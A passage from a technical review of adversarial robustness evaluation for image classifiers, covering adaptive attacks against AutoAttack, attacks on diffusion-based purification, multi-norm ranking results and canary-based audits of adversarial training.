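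No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Another limitation of a fixed test such as AutoAttack is that it is public before the next defence exists, so designers can run it as often as they like while developing a model and keep whatever happens to stop it. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, and compare it to a final evaluation on test data. If the designer then changes the defence, the attack must take the change into account.

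The maintainers of RobustBench largely accept this. They consider adaptive tests very useful but too slow to run on every model and impossible to standardise. They claim only that a fixed test is mostly accurate for the models their rules admit. The thirteen defences don't refute that claim, since several depend on randomness or detection, but they show that a good AutoAttack score is by itself weak evidence that a more unusual design is robust.

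### Diffusion purification

Defences that purify images with a diffusion model are a recent example of such a design. The purifier adds random noise to an image, removes it in many small steps and passes the result to a classifier. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why AutoAttack fails against these defences: the gradient through so many steps vanishes or explodes, storing the steps takes too much memory, and the random noise changes the result from one run to the next.

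According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most designers of purification defences had thought the strongest adaptive attack was BPDA, which only approximates the purifier's gradient. The original test of DiffPure, a well-known purifier, was more demanding. It calculated the gradient through the whole purification process using the adjoint method, which works backwards through the steps without storing them all.

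*DiffAttack* splits the purification process into segments to save memory, and adds a loss term rewarding changes that make the purifier's reconstruction inaccurate. In 2025, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu published DiffBreak, a toolkit that computes the gradient correctly. According to *Auto-ART*'s summary of their results, earlier tests had used flawed gradients and purified each image only once. With both errors corrected, the robustness of diffusion purification collapsed.

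The number of purifications matters because the defence is random. Suppose an altered image fools the classifier in 30% of runs. The defence would pass a one-run test 70% of the time, but an attacker who can keep submitting the image will almost certainly succeed at least once. A defender can purify each image many times and take a majority vote, which would classify this image correctly because most runs are right. The attacker then needs a change that fools the classifier in more than half of the runs. Kassis and colleagues broke the majority-vote versions too.

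DiffBreak also includes an attack that spreads smooth, low-frequency patterns over the image. It limits the changes by a measure of how similar two pictures look, rather than by an Lp norm. In *TARO*, this attack reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%. That result doesn't establish the purifiers' accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255, because the attack may exceed that limit. The attack may therefore expose a scope failure in addition to the search failure exposed by the corrected gradients.

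*TARO*'s own purifier remained much more robust under the low-frequency attack and also resisted examples transferred from a standard purifier. But its designers ran these tests, and DiffPure's history is a reason to wait for an independent attack.

### The same models under other distances

Even a perfect search at L∞ 8/255 doesn't measure robustness to other changes. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) was the first leaderboard to cover many kinds of change at many strengths. It tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including Lp changes, spatial distortions and colour changes, each at 20 strengths. The models had improved on average, but under the worst-case attack every one did worse than random guessing. The highest strengths probably explain much of this result, and it doesn't mean that every model fails under small changes of every type.

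*Adversarial Frontiers* deals with the choice of limit by measuring accuracy at every limit. For each image, several attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, and d(x) is the smallest that any of them finds. Accuracy at a limit ε is then

ρ(ε) = share of images with d(x) > ε.

Like any score from attacks, the curve is an upper bound on true accuracy.

Scionis and colleagues built a separate combination of attacks for L0, L1, L2 and L∞. They repeatedly added the attack that improved the results most per query, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They selected the attacks using 17 models and tested the combinations on 13 others.

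At AutoAttack's usual limits, the 12,000-query combinations left accuracy lower than AutoAttack did, by an average of 1.5 points under L2 and 0.6 points under L1. Under L∞, AutoAttack left accuracy 0.2 points lower than the combinations did. The two methods agree closely on L∞, where researchers have done most of their testing. The L2 difference was largest for one ImageNet model, which kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination, so AutoAttack had missed errors on at least 4.8% of the images.

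To rank models, Scionis and colleagues compared the area under each model's curve with that of an imaginary model that handles every image as well as the best real model does. The table gives the ranks of five of their 20 CIFAR-10 models and each one's accuracy under AutoAttack at two common limits.

| Trained against | L0 rank | L1 rank | L2 rank | L∞ rank | Accuracy, L1 12 | Accuracy, L∞ 8/255 |
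|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (Gowal et al.) | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 | 9.1% | 66.5% |
| L2 (Rade et al.) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| L1 (Jiang et al.) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 | 52.0% | 35.5% |
| L1, L2 and L∞ (Maini et al.) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 41.3% | 35.5% |
| L0 (Zhong et al.) | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The best L∞ model ranks in the bottom half for the other three distances. Someone who chose the top model on an L∞ leaderboard would get one of the weaker models against an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot. Rankings are more consistent on ImageNet, where the same three models are near the top for all four distances.

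Rankings also changed with the size of the limit. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places across the limits tested. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Most of these L∞ changes must involve limits below the usual one, because Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose order reversed above it.

All the attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't properly assess defences that mask gradients, and they suggest adding black-box attacks. The L0 and L1 results for L∞-trained models need particular caution, because the thresholds in Mądry's MNIST network hid errors from gradient-based attacks. Any errors missed in the same way would make these scores too high, so the models could be less robust to L0 and L1 attacks than reported.

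These results also cast doubt on the figures in *Auto-ART*, which reports that, for ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, accuracy averaged over several distances was 12.3 points below the L∞ score, and accuracy under the worst distance was 23.5 points below. Accuracy in the worst case over several distances can't be higher than accuracy under L1 alone. But in *Adversarial Frontiers*, eleven L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models were on average 50.5 points less accurate under L1 12 than under L∞ 8/255, and the smallest drop was 34.6 points. These figures exclude a twelfth model, which had no accuracy left even under L∞.

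*Auto-ART*'s settings may explain the difference. It lists L1 limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10, all below 12, and its only L1 attack is EAD, which is weaker than newer attacks. It doesn't specify which limits produced the two averages or how many images the test used, and it shows separate results for only four of the ten models. Its abstract also calls the 23.5 points the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, but the results section gives that gap as 11.2. Other work finds an effect in the same direction, but neither figure reliably measures its size.

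*Auto-ART*'s check for masked gradients is also questionable. It flags the fast single-step model of Wong, Rice and Kolter, yet in Croce and Hein's tests the DLR version of APGD alone reduced that model's accuracy to 43.22%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 43.21%. If the model's gradients had hidden many errors, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, should have found more of them.

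### Planted weak points

AutoAttack also reports only an average, which can hide weak images. Jung and Szyller look for such weak points with their canaries, the training images to which they give false labels. To choose the canaries, they compute a score for each image from a reference model:

score = m(x) − ε·‖∇m(x)‖₁,

where m(x) is the logit for the true class minus the highest other logit, and ‖∇m(x)‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the gradient's entries. If the model were linear, this would be the smallest margin an attacker could reach within the L∞ limit. For example, with a margin of 2, a gradient sum of 100 and a limit of 8/255, the score is about −1.1, so the attacker should be able to change the label. The images with the lowest scores become canaries.

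The table compares the standard score with how often the attack restores the canaries' true labels, for three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. MART is a variant that gives more weight to images the model gets wrong.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, no canaries | Robust accuracy, 1% canaries | Attack success, ordinary images | Attack success, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's | 49.43% | 51.31% | 36.82% | 91.10% |
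| MART | 52.99% | 52.72% | 35.49% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 50.83% | 49.79% | 38.65% | 64.29% |

The canaries changed the standard score by less than two points. This is unsurprising, because the test set contains no canaries, but it confirms that weak points elsewhere do not show up in the score. Many canaries also failed under much smaller changes than the test allowed. With Mądry's training, the attack restored 61.13% of the learned canaries at 4/255, half the usual limit.

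The audit is less suitable for ranking the three methods. It counts only canaries whose false label the model has learned, and the share of canaries learned ranged from 67.4% for Mądry's training to 98.0% for TRADES, so the audit tested each method on a different set of images. Restoring a true label may also be easier than causing an ordinary error, since the rest of the training data supports the true label.

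Jung and Szyller also audited two defences that issue certificates. Randomised smoothing certified an average L2 radius of 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. CROWN-IBP certified an average L∞ radius of 0.0459 for ordinary images and 0.0090 for canaries. No attack succeeded inside a certified radius. With these defences, each canary's small radius showed that it was a weak image before anyone attacked it.
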